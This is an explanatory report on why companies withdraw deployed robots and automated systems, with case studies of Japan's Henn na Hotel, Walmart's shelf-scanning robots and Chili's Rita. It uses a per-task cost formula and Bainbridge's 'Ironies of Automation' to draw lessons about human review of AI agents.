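# Why companies withdraw deployed robots and automated systems, and what this suggests about AI agents

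## What it means to withdraw an automated system, and the costs that decide it

A withdrawal is an organisation's decision to stop using an automated system that was already doing real work. Companies have withdrawn hotel robots, supermarket shelf scanners, cashierless checkouts, driverless taxis, software that took drive-through orders and software that counted stock. Most of these systems worked well enough in demonstrations to be deployed with customers or staff. Companies removed them later, often after daily use revealed costs that a demonstration does not show.

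The same question now applies to AI agents. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous quantity of existing text. An AI agent is software built on such a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or other systems. When a customer asks about a missing parcel, a plain chatbot writes a reply, while an agent with the right permissions can first look up the order, check the courier's tracking page and issue a refund. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and connecting code that let a model plan, keep track of details and pursue a goal with much less human oversight.

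There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over long periods. These differences matter little for cost, because under any of these definitions the owner pays for the software, the people who work with it and its mistakes.

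### What counts as a withdrawal

A cancelled pilot, meaning a trial that the organisation ends before it depends on the result, does not count as "real work". The label alone is poor evidence, because a company can still call a system a pilot when a hundred branches rely on it. Staffing is a better guide, because it shows whether the organisation had begun to leave the machine work that people would otherwise have done.

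A temporary suspension is a stop with a stated intention to restart. Some become withdrawals when the owner gives up on restarting, and for a while nobody outside the company can tell whether the system has been suspended or withdrawn.

Many withdrawals are partial, in that companies remove a system from some settings or tasks and keep it in others. Japan's Henn na Hotel removed about half of its 240 robots, according to *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* in Communications of the ACM. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2024) reports that Target, Walmart and Dollar General have cut back their self-checkout lanes, often citing theft. None of the three has given up the machines altogether.

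Changing suppliers is also different from withdrawing automation. If a company ends one contract and gives the task to another vendor's machine, that counts against the first product but is little evidence of whether automation suits the task. Rehiring staff is not a withdrawal either if the system keeps running. The company may only have found that it needs more people working alongside the machine than it had planned, though headlines tend to treat the rehiring as a reversal.

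Researchers who count such decisions use other definitions. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, define abandonment as a decision to stop building or using an AI system, so their count includes projects that never reached a customer. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, define it as a decision to give up a system because of actual or potential harm. A hotel's decision to scrap a slow but harmless robot porter would meet only the first definition.

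### The saving per task

Whether an automated system is worth keeping depends, to a first approximation, on what it saves each time it does the job:

**saving per task = h − a − r·v − e·L − m/n**

The first term, h, is the cost of having a person do the task, and a is the cost of running the machine for the same task. The review rate r is the share of outputs that a person checks or corrects, and v is the cost of one review. The rate of uncaught errors is e, and L is the average loss from each one. The fixed upkeep over some period is m, and n is the number of tasks the machine does in that period, so m/n is the upkeep per task.

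Some invented figures show how the terms behave. Let a person cost $1.00 per task and the machine $0.10. A review costs $0.80, 1% of outputs carry an uncaught error, each such error loses $20, and upkeep comes to $0.20 per task. If people review 70% of the outputs, the sum is

1.00 − 0.10 − (0.70 × 0.80) − (0.01 × 20) − 0.20 = −0.06

and the owner loses six cents on every task, even though the machine runs at a tenth of the price of a person. If people review only 5%, the sum is

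1.00 − 0.10 − (0.05 × 0.80) − (0.01 × 20) − 0.20 = 0.46

and the owner saves 46 cents. The saving disappears at a review rate of 62.5%. A demonstration displays h and a, the two terms that flatter the machine most.

Real figures follow a similar pattern. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, estimates that an expert costs $361 on average to do a task and $86 to review a model's attempt. On running cost alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. When the expert had to review every attempt, and redo the task unless the model's version was better, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper. With the older GPT-4o, the same procedure cost more than having the expert do the task alone. Newer models fail less often, which reduces the redoing but not the reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates from the same data that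 review time alone would limit the speed gain to 3.6 times, however good the model's work.

The invented example overstates the saving in one respect, because it changes r and leaves e alone. Suppose reviewers pick outputs at random and catch every error they see. If 1% of outputs carry an uncaught error while people check 70%, the machine's error rate must be about 3.3%, because only three in ten errors escape review. If the review rate drops to 5%, nearly all of them escape. The uncaught error rate rises to about 3.2%, the loss from errors rises to 63 cents, and the saving shrinks from 46 cents to less than three. To save the full 46 cents, the owner needs a more accurate machine or a way to send reviewers only the doubtful outputs.

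*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should review an output. Review lowers the expected loss only when the probability that the output is correct falls below 1 − (the error rate left after review) − (review cost ÷ loss per error). With the invented figures and perfect reviewers, the threshold is 96%. If reviewed outputs are still wrong 1% of the time, it drops to 95%, because imperfect review prevents less loss.

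That rule assumes that reviewers know how often the machine errs. Lijo tested what happens when they are wrong, using an AI model to review briefs that each contained nine figures. When the instructions understated the true error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment tested software, so it is weak evidence about people, but it shows how a falling r can look like progress while e rises.

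The loss per error varies far more between uses than the other terms. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest roughly $1 for a wrong result from a shopping site's search engine and over $100 for a mistake in medical notes. They conclude that errors probably cost far more than running the model wherever the work matters. Even in the invented example, a 1% uncaught error rate costs twice as much as running the machine.

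The cost of upkeep per task depends on scale. Cognicept sells remote assistance for robots, in which a person at a distance takes over when a robot gets stuck. Michael Sayre of Cognicept told Communications of the ACM that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator fully employed. The robot maker Savioke had 60 in hotels, so an operator of its own would have been idle most of the day on full pay. Savioke bought the service from Cognicept, which could spread the cost over several firms' robots.

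An agent's review rate also depends on what the company counts as one output. If an agent takes twelve actions to issue a refund, a reviewer could check once at the end or after each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once the sequence of actions grows long, and recommends checks at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

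### Seven causes, and where each one enters

Four causes of withdrawal are operational, meaning that they arise from running the system. Brittleness means that the system works under expected conditions but fails when they vary in ordinary ways. Hidden human workload is work by staff, contractors or customers that keeps the system going but is missing from its description or budget. Customer rejection means that users avoid the system, complain about it or work around it, even when it does its task. Maintenance cost is the continuing cost of repairing, updating and retraining the system and adapting its surroundings to it. Observers often confuse these causes with harm to people, legal or regulatory action, and changes of strategy, any of which can lead a company to withdraw a profitable system.

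| Cause | Test | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Does it do well in its usual setting and fail when the lighting, the layout or the wording changes a little? | r and e |
| Hidden human workload | Would the service stop if people who appear nowhere in its budget stayed at home? | r·v, at its true size |
| Customer rejection | Do people ask for a human even when the machine gets it right? | n falls, so m/n rises |
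| Maintenance cost | Do the bills keep coming when nothing unusual has happened? | m |
| Harm to people | Did it injure or wrong someone, and would the owner have stopped it for that reason alone? | e·L, with a rare and very large L |
| Legal or regulatory action | Did a court, a regulator or a new law take the choice away from the owner? | Outside the formula; can force r up or n to zero |
| Change of strategy | Would the owner have dropped it even if it had worked and paid as planned? | Outside the formula |

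Brittleness is easy to miss in a trial, because the people who run a trial usually choose its conditions. In *Brittle by Design?* (2026), software trained to coordinate a firefighting mission did very well when the fire started at the point used in training, but proved brittle when the starting point moved. *One year in a forest* (2026), a study of autonomous navigation in a subarctic forest, notes that a short assessment can make a fragile system look stable. Brittleness also adds to upkeep. A narrow system cannot adapt to new conditions, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out, so each departure from its training requires slow and expensive human repair.

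Much of the research on hidden workload starts from Fox and colleagues' *Patchwork* (2023), a study of two American waste-handling sites where frontline workers constantly calibrated, unjammed and repaired the machines. Fox and colleagues use "patchwork" to mean the labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. Workers do the machine's job when it fails, watch for the next failure, and rearrange the surroundings to suit the machine. As *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) notes in summarising the study, patchwork hides both the system's shortcomings and the workers who make up for them. This hidden labour also distorts the accounts. An owner who believes that people review 5% of outputs when they review 70% will see a saving of 46 cents per task on paper but actually lose six cents.

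Customers do some of this work unpaid. Moradi and colleagues call self-checkout "pseudo-automation" because the machine moves the cashier's task to the shopper. The shop doesn't pay for the shopper's time, so that time affects the formula only once people start to avoid the machine. If half of them do, n halves, and upkeep per task in the invented example rises from 20 cents to 40. Sales lost to annoyed customers are a further cost, which the formula leaves out.

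Maintenance problems can stop even a modest machine from working. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) describes a robot barista whose coffee machine broke down in its second week and stayed out of use until a member of the research team repaired it. The written instructions for switching the system on also left out a step, and only some of the staff knew the fix.

Telling the causes apart in a real case takes judgement. A robotaxi that injures a pedestrian may be brittle as well as harmful, and the regulator may step in the same week. A company may also cite a "change of strategy" to avoid saying that its machine was losing money. Johnson and colleagues, who worked from public documents, suspected that shareholder pressure and financial projections were behind some decisions that the documents explained in other ways.

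### Bainbridge's argument

The formula assumes that the reviewer costs a fixed amount, v, and catches a steady share of errors. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why that is wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble.

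The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are likely to be awkward, and nobody has planned them as a job. They amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults, because people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. They also lack a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have time for that. The job also demands more skill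 than usual at that point, because something has gone wrong.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also has to judge the work of a computer that the company installed because it did the job better than the operator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

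A falling review rate pushes up other terms in the formula. The cases that still reach a person are harder, which raises the cost of a review, v. The person is also out of practice, which raises the rate of uncaught errors, e. Regular training is the remedy, but it adds to m. The rise in v may matter least. At a 5% review rate, tripling the cost of a review to $2.40 reduces the saving by only eight cents, whereas an increase in uncaught errors from 1% to 2% reduces it by twenty cents.

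Later evidence supports the argument in part. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers and found that shoppers with easy baskets went to self-checkout, leaving cashiers with the more strenuous transactions. On the loss of practice, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy in several clinics. After the clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could explain some of the drop. Simulator tests of airline pilots complicate Bainbridge's account a little, because pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

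Some regulators already act on this worry. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. Gan and Gan also give a reason why a careful organisation might still let skill decline. In their model, a better automated checker makes each hour of human practice less valuable while the checker works. In one example with assumed values, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors in normal running but 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% in normal running and 75.0% when the checker first fails.

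Two later works apply the argument to AI. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds Bainbridge's warnings still relevant and adds five new ironies, including the difficulty of knowing an AI system's limits. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) draws on the same research to discuss coding agents, which read a request, choose an operation and run it while the user sees a single turn in a chat window.

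Bainbridge's argument applies imperfectly to office work, because the operators it describes had seconds or minutes to act, and much office work can wait. Bainbridge wrote that a machine should stop itself where stopping is simple and inexpensive, and that people who are free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". An agent that halts before sending a doubtful refund gives its reviewer time to think, but the reviewer will still be out of practice.

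## The robots at Japan's Henn na Hotel

The Henn na Hotel opened in July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a Dutch-themed amusement park in Sasebo, near Nagasaki. "Henn na" means "strange" and puns on the Japanese word for change. In *スマートホテルプロジェクトについて* ("On the smart hotel project"), published six months before the opening, Huis Ten Bosch (2015) promised a low-cost hotel that would save on construction, energy and labour. Robots would work at reception, carry bags, store luggage and clean. Hideo Sawada, who headed both the park and the travel company H.I.S., maintained that the robots were there for efficiency, not as a gimmick, as Snyder reported in *There are robot receptionists at this Japanese hotel* (2015).

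The hotel started with 80 robots and later had 243, according to CoStar News' *Bye, Robot* (2019). Raconteur reports that the hotel meanwhile cut its human staff from 30 to seven, leaving about one employee for every 20 rooms.

In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hotel had got rid of more than half of its 243 robots. Most English-language accounts retell that article, *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots*. The Journal's Alastair Gale also described his night at the hotel on NPR, and the transcript is WFAE's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019). In October 2018 a Japanese broadcaster had already reported the sharp drop in robots, according to *Potentials and Issues of An Robot Hotel* (Kodama, 2020). Kodama also lists a newspaper article of 12 January 2019 whose headline gave a drop from 27 kinds of robot to 15.

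Most of the 243 robots were probably the same model. Sharp built a bedside assistant called Churi for the hotel and installed 72 for the opening, one per room, with 144 planned once a second wing was ready. These figures come from JEITA's *コンシェルジュロボット「ちゅーりーロボ」及び「ポーターロボット」* (2015), an entry in a Japanese electronics industry publication. If Sharp delivered all 144, Churi made up 59% of the robots, and its removal alone would account for the reported cut. Kodama writes that the hotel did remove every Churi. The reported cut therefore mainly reflects the failure of one product.

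### The assistant in the bedroom

Churi was a talking doll about 33 centimetres tall, modelled on the park's mascot. A guest could tell it to switch the lights on or off, set an alarm or give the weather, and Sharp's specification listed little else. The hotel needed Churi to do much more, because guests relied on it to reach the front desk. The managers had been confident enough in the robots to leave telephones out of the rooms, according to Futurism's *Japan's Robot Hotel Just Laid Off Half Its Robots*.

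Churi could not do that job. Hotel Management Network reports that guests asked when the theme park opened and got no answer. For the first eight months, Churi worked only in Japanese. The hotel added English when it opened its second wing in March 2016, as Huis Ten Bosch announced in *変なホテル 第２期棟が３月１５日に開業* (2016), but Churi still struggled with accents, according to South China Morning Post's *AI fail*. The hotel eventually put a person at the front desk to answer guests' questions.

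In the best-known failure, Churi mistook a guest's snoring for a request and woke the guest every few hours asking for it to be repeated. A device that listens for speech has to distinguish sounds meant for it from other sounds, and asking again about an unclear one is sensible when the guest is awake. But snoring is one of the most ordinary sounds in a bedroom, so this is a clear case of brittleness, and a daytime demonstration would never have revealed it.

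Guests then rejected the robots. *Turndown Service* (2019) in Harper's, a collage of guests' TripAdvisor comments, includes "Churi is kind of a hassle" and a complaint that it kept talking after being asked to be quiet. Kodama attributes the cut to such complaints, about robots that responded to snoring. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 346, *Robots in Japanese Hotel Annoyed Guests and Failed to Handle Simple Tasks*, although lost sleep seems to have been the worst harm.

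### Reception, luggage and the concierge

The reception robots, including the velociraptors that made the hotel famous, were supposed to replace desk clerks, but they mostly gave instructions while guests checked themselves in using a terminal. According to Kodama, guests originally pressed a button, wrote their name and other details on a paper form, put the form in a box, and then typed their name into the terminal, which issued a key card.

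The robots could not copy the passports that foreign guests had to show. Gale told NPR that a member of staff came out from behind a curtain to do it. The robots' looks may have made this limitation more noticeable. Leung (2024) watched hotel visitors meet android receptionists and concluded in *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot* that a more realistic face leads people to expect human behaviour, though the sample was small and all the visitors were Asian.

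Sharp also supplied two porter robots, each weighing about 90 kilograms and able to carry 50 kilograms. A guest entered a room number on the touchscreen and followed the robot to the door. The porters could reach only 24 rooms, one in six if all 144 were in use, because they could not climb stairs or go outdoors. Hotel Management Network adds that they failed in rain or snow and got stuck when they tried to pass each other, so staff carried the bags instead.

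The porter robots' problem with weather is an example of brittleness. Their problem with stairs is harder to excuse, because the hotel's plans showed two-storey buildings before any robot arrived. The porters' upkeep per delivery was also higher because they served so few rooms.

The main concierge robot in the lobby was meant to answer guests' questions, but it could not handle those about flight schedules or nearby attractions. Staff took over that work too. Guests ask such questions in any hotel, so the robot failed under ordinary conditions.

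The robotic arm that stored luggage in the lobby had a better record. It was an industrial robot of a type that normally loads boxes in a warehouse, according to Highlighting Japan's *Smart, Weird and Wonderful* (2016). The People Space's *Are these the first robot redundancies?* (2019) judged that it did its work effectively. The arm stayed in one place, repeated one movement and did not have to understand anyone. Popular Science's *Robot-run hotels are here, but guests have mixed reviews* finds that robots across the industry do better at repetitive, predictable tasks than at dealing with guests. But the robot porters also had a repetitive task, carrying luggage, and they failed at it because they could not cope with the building.

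### Workload and ageing machines

By the time of Gale's visit, the seven employees were spending most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when the robots couldn't, and management was relying on overtime to get the work done. The cut from 30 employees to seven showed up in the accounts as a saving, but it left the remaining staff to look after 243 machines. Raconteur reports that the hotel later had to hire more staff to deal with complaints. After the hotel removed the robots, a long-serving employee said that work had become easier because guests called less often for help with them.

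The company broadly accepted this. Tatsuya Fukuda of H.I.S. told the South China Morning Post that the hotel was bringing back human staff to maintain its standard of service. Sawada said using robots had shown that in some places they are unnecessary or "just annoy people".

The hotel also discarded several robots because they had become outdated and replacements cost too much, according to Hotel Management Network. Obsolescence is a maintenance cost even when nothing breaks, because a machine that works as well as it did when it was delivered can still lose value as its users come to expect more.

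Churi is an example of this. By 2019 it was competing with guests' phones. Apple's Siri and the assistants in smart speakers from Amazon and Google could answer questions that Churi could not, and their makers kept improving them at no cost to the hotel. Guests also paid for their phones and replaced them every few years. To keep up, the hotel would have had to improve or replace the device in every room. Software updates could do part of this, as the addition of English suggests, but a better microphone or a faster processor would require new hardware.

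Suppose, for illustration, that a bedside robot costs $1,000 and the owner expects to use it for ten years, or $100 a year. If the owner scraps it after three and a half years, roughly the age of the first Churis when the Journal's report appeared, the cost is $286 a year. The cost per task rises further as guests switch to their phones.

Huis Ten Bosch had anticipated this problem in its 2015 announcement, which warned that newer technology might well appear within a few years and gave that as the reason for calling the place a hotel that promises to keep changing. Predicting obsolescence did not reduce its cost, but it might have been a reason to rent the robots, or to try a dozen before ordering one for every room.

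Replacement cost cannot fully explain the withdrawal, though, because the hotel soon bought another talking robot. Kodama reports that RoBoHoN, a small humanoid, replaced Churi, and cites a June 2019 news story about the change. In the bedrooms, then, the withdrawal was partly a switch to a different robot.

The newer robots needed security work as well as charging and repairs. At the chain's branch in Maihama, near Tokyo Disneyland, a weakness in a bedside robot called Tapia could have let a malicious guest watch and listen to later occupants of the room. No guest would have noticed the fault. The company collected the robots, found no unauthorised software on any of them and added protection to them all.

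### What stayed

Accounts disagree about whether the hotel removed the dinosaurs. Hotel Management Network, Digital Trends' *A Japanese hotel fires half its robot staff* and the South China Morning Post say it did, but the NPR broadcast with Gale reported that they were still at the front desk. Gale had been there, and the first two outlets were summarising the Journal, so NPR's version deserves more weight on the Sasebo hotel. The South China Morning Post's account is harder to dismiss because the paper had spoken to a company official, but it did not quote Fukuda about the dinosaurs.

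Other hotels in the chain clearly still use robots. SoraNews24's *Henn na Hotel Haneda* (2025) describes robots at the reception desk of a branch near Tokyo's Haneda airport. Lokmat Times' *Dinosaurs at the Front Desk?* (2026) reports that a video of a robot dinosaur check-in at the chain went viral in January 2026.

The chain also grew. In 2017, H.I.S. announced ten more robot-staffed hotels (*H.I.S. to open 10 more robot-staffed hotels in Japan*, The Jakarta Post, 2017). *World's First Robot-Staffed Hotels Make Business Travel Inroads* counted nine in operation during 2018, and Kodama counted 13 after the cut, so Raconteur is wrong to say that the planned hotels never materialised.

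The newer branches use robots more selectively. Briefly's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* summarises a WIRED article in which a spokeswoman said the chain decides case by case, depending on the location and the market. Holograms can provide the spectacle without joints that need servicing. At one Tokyo branch, holograms of a samurai, a ninja and a dinosaur greet guests at an unstaffed desk, according to Tokyo Updates' *Travel Tech Tokyo*.

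Staffing also stayed low. Kodama reports seven people for 100 rooms at Maihama and ten for 200 at Haneda, though both figures date from before the cut. One employee might serve guests, keep the accounts, look after equipment and set room prices. Mark's *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (2026) describes a Tokyo branch where, in September 2026, robots still handled greetings and check-in while human "stagehands" dealt with mishaps and tidied the bedrooms. Managers there have claimed that robots could eventually save 75% of labour costs. The Sasebo hotel did not sustain a staff reduction of about that size, from 30 employees to seven.

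### The publicity explanation

Some observers think the robots were mainly an advertisement. If so, the hotel removed them because the novelty had worn off, and their poor work had little to do with it. There is some evidence for this view. An AFP caption in Lifestyle.INQ's *Robotel* calls the weird check-in "exactly the point" of the chain. At the Ginza branch, a manager told Traveller, in *Tokyo's robot hotel, Japan*, that the robots were "a great novelty", while Fukuda praised their productivity to the same visitor. Kodama argues that novelty attracts first-time guests more easily than repeat ones, especially among business travellers who would rather have a cheaper room.

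A robot velociraptor at reception can attract guests, so the hotel may gain from it even if a person has to copy every passport. Counting only the savings per task leaves out this publicity income, which a shelf-scanning robot of the kind Walmart withdrew doesn't bring in.

But fading novelty does not explain well which robots were removed. If it had driven the cut, the dinosaurs should have gone first, since they had little else to offer. Instead, the chain kept putting dinosaurs and androids at its front desks, while the Sasebo hotel removed Churi, which woke guests up. The hotel would have had to pay overtime and deal with complaints however famous the robots were. Publicity explains why the chain kept robots at reception much better than it explains why Churi and the porters were removed.

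There is little evidence on whether guests had lost interest. Kodama takes the chain's absence from a 2019 satisfaction ranking of Japanese business hotels as a sign that guests were not especially impressed. But the ranking left out brands with fewer than 300 respondents, so a chain of 13 hotels may have been too small to qualify. Repeat-booking figures from before and after the cut would be a better test, but none of these accounts includes them.

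## Walmart's shelf-scanning robots and other robots removed from public places

In November 2020, Walmart ended its contract with Bossa Nova Robotics, a start-up whose robots were scanning shelves in about 500 Walmart stores, as The Spoon's *Walmart to Stop Using Bossa Nova's Shelf-Scanning Robots* (2020) reported. Unlike the talking dolls at the Henn na Hotel, which had failed at ordinary requests, these robots seem to have done roughly what the company wanted. Walmart stopped using them because employees who were already walking the aisles could supply much the same information.

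Walmart wanted that information because it loses a sale when a shopper cannot find a product. IHL Group, a research firm, estimated that this problem costs retailers nearly a trillion dollars a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). Employees had little time to look for gaps. They scanned the shelves only about twice a week, according to Fortune's *Walmart Is Putting Shelf-Scanning Robots in Over 50 U.S. Stores* (2017).

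### From a scan to a restocking task

The robot was a wheeled base with a tower of cameras, about two metres tall. It compared the shelves with a planogram, a plan of the store that shows where each product belongs (Robotics & Automation News, 2017). It took colour photographs and depth images as it drove along an aisle, according to The Robot Report's *Bossa Nova Robotics Shelf-Scanning Robots*. It read the barcodes on the shelf to determine which product belonged in each spot, and used image-recognition software to identify what was there. A computer on the robot then sent the data to Bossa Nova's cloud software for analysis.

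If the software found a gap, an employee received an alert on a handheld device and went to restock the shelf. Staff also corrected wrong prices and moved misplaced products. The robot could do none of this itself, so a scan was useful only if employees acted on it.

In 2017 Jeremy King, Walmart's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the robots were 50% more productive than employees and scanned three times faster. By January 2020 the company was reporting that checks which once took up to two weeks now happened twice a day, and it planned to expand their use to 1,000 stores.

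These figures measure scanning, but the purpose of scanning was to keep products on the shelves. When the Los Angeles Times asked how far the robots had reduced shortages, a Walmart executive said only that the number had improved. Supermarket News' *For Walmart, No Ifs, Ands or Bots* mentions unverified online comments in which some employees said that some stores received inaccurate data, while others blamed untidy stores. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the robots added to sales.

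### Why Walmart stopped

Walmart confirmed the decision on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company called the robots "one idea we tried in roughly 500 stores", according to Reuters in The Express Tribune's *Walmart drops plans to use robots for tracking inventory* (2020), and gave no reason for dropping them. The reported reasons come from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal.

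Some of those people said that Walmart had found other methods, some of them simpler, that proved just as useful. This judgement about quality is fairly favorable to the robots, since it implies that they were useful.

They also said that online orders had surged during the pandemic, so Walmart had more employees walking the store to collect them, and those employees were noticing what had run out. The human cost of the task, h in the formula, had been high when an employee had to make a special trip to check the shelves, but an employee already standing in front of an empty shelf needs only a few seconds to report it.

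A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a robot costs $60 a day per store and replaces shelf checks that cost $200 in wages, saving $140. Then the store takes on order pickers, who record 300 gaps a day at five seconds each. That takes 25 minutes, or $7.50 in wages at $18 an hour. The robot works as well as before, but it now costs eight times as much as the alternative. To justify its cost, it has to find problems the pickers miss that are worth at least $52.50 a day.

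Pickers probably miss a lot. They visit only the shelves their orders require, and as Peter Charness, a retail commentator, pointed out in RetailWire's *Will Walmart's decision to scrap robots have far-ranging effects?* (2020), they work under time pressure. They have little reason to notice a wrong price label. Walmart evidently decided that catching what pickers miss was not worth paying for, although it published no costs. RetailWire's statement that employees could do the job "at a lower cost" is a reasonable reading of the Journal's report, but Walmart did not say so.

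The other reported reason is that John Furner, the head of Walmart's American business, worried about how shoppers reacted to the robots. The evidence for this is weaker, because it came from only one of the Journal's sources, according to Dean (2020), in *Walmart scrapped plans to let these 6-foot-tall robots check inventory at stores*. Bossa Nova had designed the base to draw attention away from the tower, and its business chief told Vanian (2018) that none of the customers who were asked to describe the robot had realised how tall it was. He was not a neutral source, but he also told Good Morning America that shoppers ignored it.

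Supermarket News did not believe the explanation, because Walmart was going ahead with other robots, including machines that scrub floors in front of the same shoppers. Appearance aside, a floor scrubber also differs from a shelf scanner because it leaves the floor clean, while the scanner leaves the gaps it finds for someone else to fill. Neil Saunders, another RetailWire commentator, thought the shelf robots might have fared differently if they had filled those gaps, and called doing "a partial job" pretty useless.

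Bossa Nova cut about half its staff after the contract ended. Mirza (2020), in *Walmart drops Bossa Nova inventory program, highlighting retail robotics challenges*, warned similar firms that a giant customer can use up a start-up's resources with endless trials while developing competing products in its own laboratories. Walmart had already opened a store in 2019 where fixed cameras monitored the shelves all day.

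### Retailers that kept the robots

Other chains were buying such robots when Walmart gave them up. Schnuck Markets, a Midwestern grocer, was expanding its use of Tally, a similar robot from Simbe Robotics, from 16 stores to 62. It put Tally in all its stores in 2021, and BJ's Wholesale Club later did the same, according to a company timeline in RoboticsTomorrow (2025). Harmons, a grocer in Utah, expanded its use of Tally from five stores to 17, as Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Independent US grocery retailer Harmons deploys Simbe Tally inventory robot* (2025) reported.

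The largest recent expansion is at Kroger, which brought Tally to California in 2026 after pilots in Indianapolis and Cincinnati. According to *AI inventory robot* (Song, 2026), a store manager in the group wrote on social media that Kroger had deployed its 500th inventory robot. Walmart had reached about that many stores when it stopped, so a fleet of this size can still be withdrawn. Simbe reports more than 3,000 Tally robots under contract worldwide, but some may not be in use yet, and a supplier has little reason to announce lost customers.

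Badger Technologies' Marty, a tall grey robot with googly eyes, started out looking for spills rather than checking shelves. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that workers in the Philippines checked Marty's pictures before a call for a clean-up went out over the loudspeaker. In 2023 Badger added stock and price checks to the Martys in more than 300 Stop & Shop stores, according to Automated Warehouse's *Badger Technologies upgrades Marty robot at 300+ Stop & Shops*.

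Selling robots as a service cannot be the main reason these retailers kept their robots when Walmart did not, because Bossa Nova also sold subscriptions to the data instead of charging for its robots. Simbe's chief executive, Brad Bogolea, suggested in 2020 that the industry was moving to robots as a service so that retailers could avoid multiyear investments and hold suppliers to agreed standards.

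A chain's size may be a better explanation. Walmart could write its own software for employees' handhelds and test its own cameras, which a chain of 17 stores would struggle to do. Mirza thought robot makers should focus on smaller regional retailers for much the same reason. But Kroger, a very large chain that also fills online orders, went on buying robots.

The most plausible difference is what the retailers wanted from the scans. According to Packaging Europe, Tally robots have reportedly scanned 18 billion price tags and found 600 million gaps on shelves and 80 million errors in promotions. An order picker can report a gap but will rarely check whether last week's discount is still on the label. Simbe also has a product that lets retailers share shelf data with the brands they stock, which gives the same scan a second use. Marty looks for spills as well as checking stock, so the cost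 of its upkeep is spread over two jobs. Stop & Shop also gets publicity by taking the robot to community events, as Warehouse Automation's *How Stop & Shop promoted in-store robot Marty to brand ambassador* describes. Bossa Nova, by contrast, had refused to put googly eyes on its robots because it wanted people to see them as appliances.

None of this proves that the robots save retailers more money than they cost. The estimates of labour saved come from Simbe and are hard to reconcile. One is that its Tally robot can save up to 50 hours of work a week. But *B&R Stores Introduces Simbe's Tally Inventory Robot in Stores* (Perishable News, June 2026), a company announcement, puts the time staff typically spend on manual stock tasks at up to 30 hours. Both figures may be true of different stores, but a retailer could not work out its own saving from either.

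The robots also face cheaper or less obtrusive rivals. Morrisons was the first British chain to try Tally, then switched to AI cameras on the shelves. Simbe has added fixed sensors for busy sections (RoboticsTomorrow, *Simbe Launches Tally Spot, Becoming the Only Multimodal Store Intelligence Provider*, 2025). In July 2026 the grocery delivery company Instacart bought a start-up whose phone app lets workers record what is on the shelves (Silverstein, *Instacart acquires shelf-scanning technology startup*, 2026). This is close to the method Walmart chose in 2020, with better software. Starbucks tried to do a similar job in its cafés with automated stock counting.

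### Rita at Chili's

Chili's, an American restaurant chain, used a robot called Rita to seat guests, carry food, clear tables and sing "Happy Birthday". The chain tested Rita in 10 restaurants and then added 51 more. Four months later, in August 2022, it halted the rollout and planned to remove every Rita by the end of November, according to The Star. A spokeswoman for Brinker, which owns Chili's, said the robots were too slow to keep up with service.

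The formula for the saving per task leaves out speed, which is a serious omission for a restaurant. Suppose a party occupies a table for 60 minutes and a slow robot adds three. If people are queuing for a seat, each table serves 3.8 parties over a four-hour evening instead of four, a loss of about 5% of the evening's customers. The lost revenue could easily exceed what the robot saves in wages.

Kevin Hochman, Brinker's chief executive, said that the company "didn't have a line of sight to a return" on such projects. He looked instead at kitchen equipment that would shorten cooking times and free tables sooner. Hochman had taken over only in June, so a change of strategy may have played a part, but Brinker seems to have dropped Rita because it saw a better use for the money, much as Walmart chose order pickers over Bossa Nova's robots.

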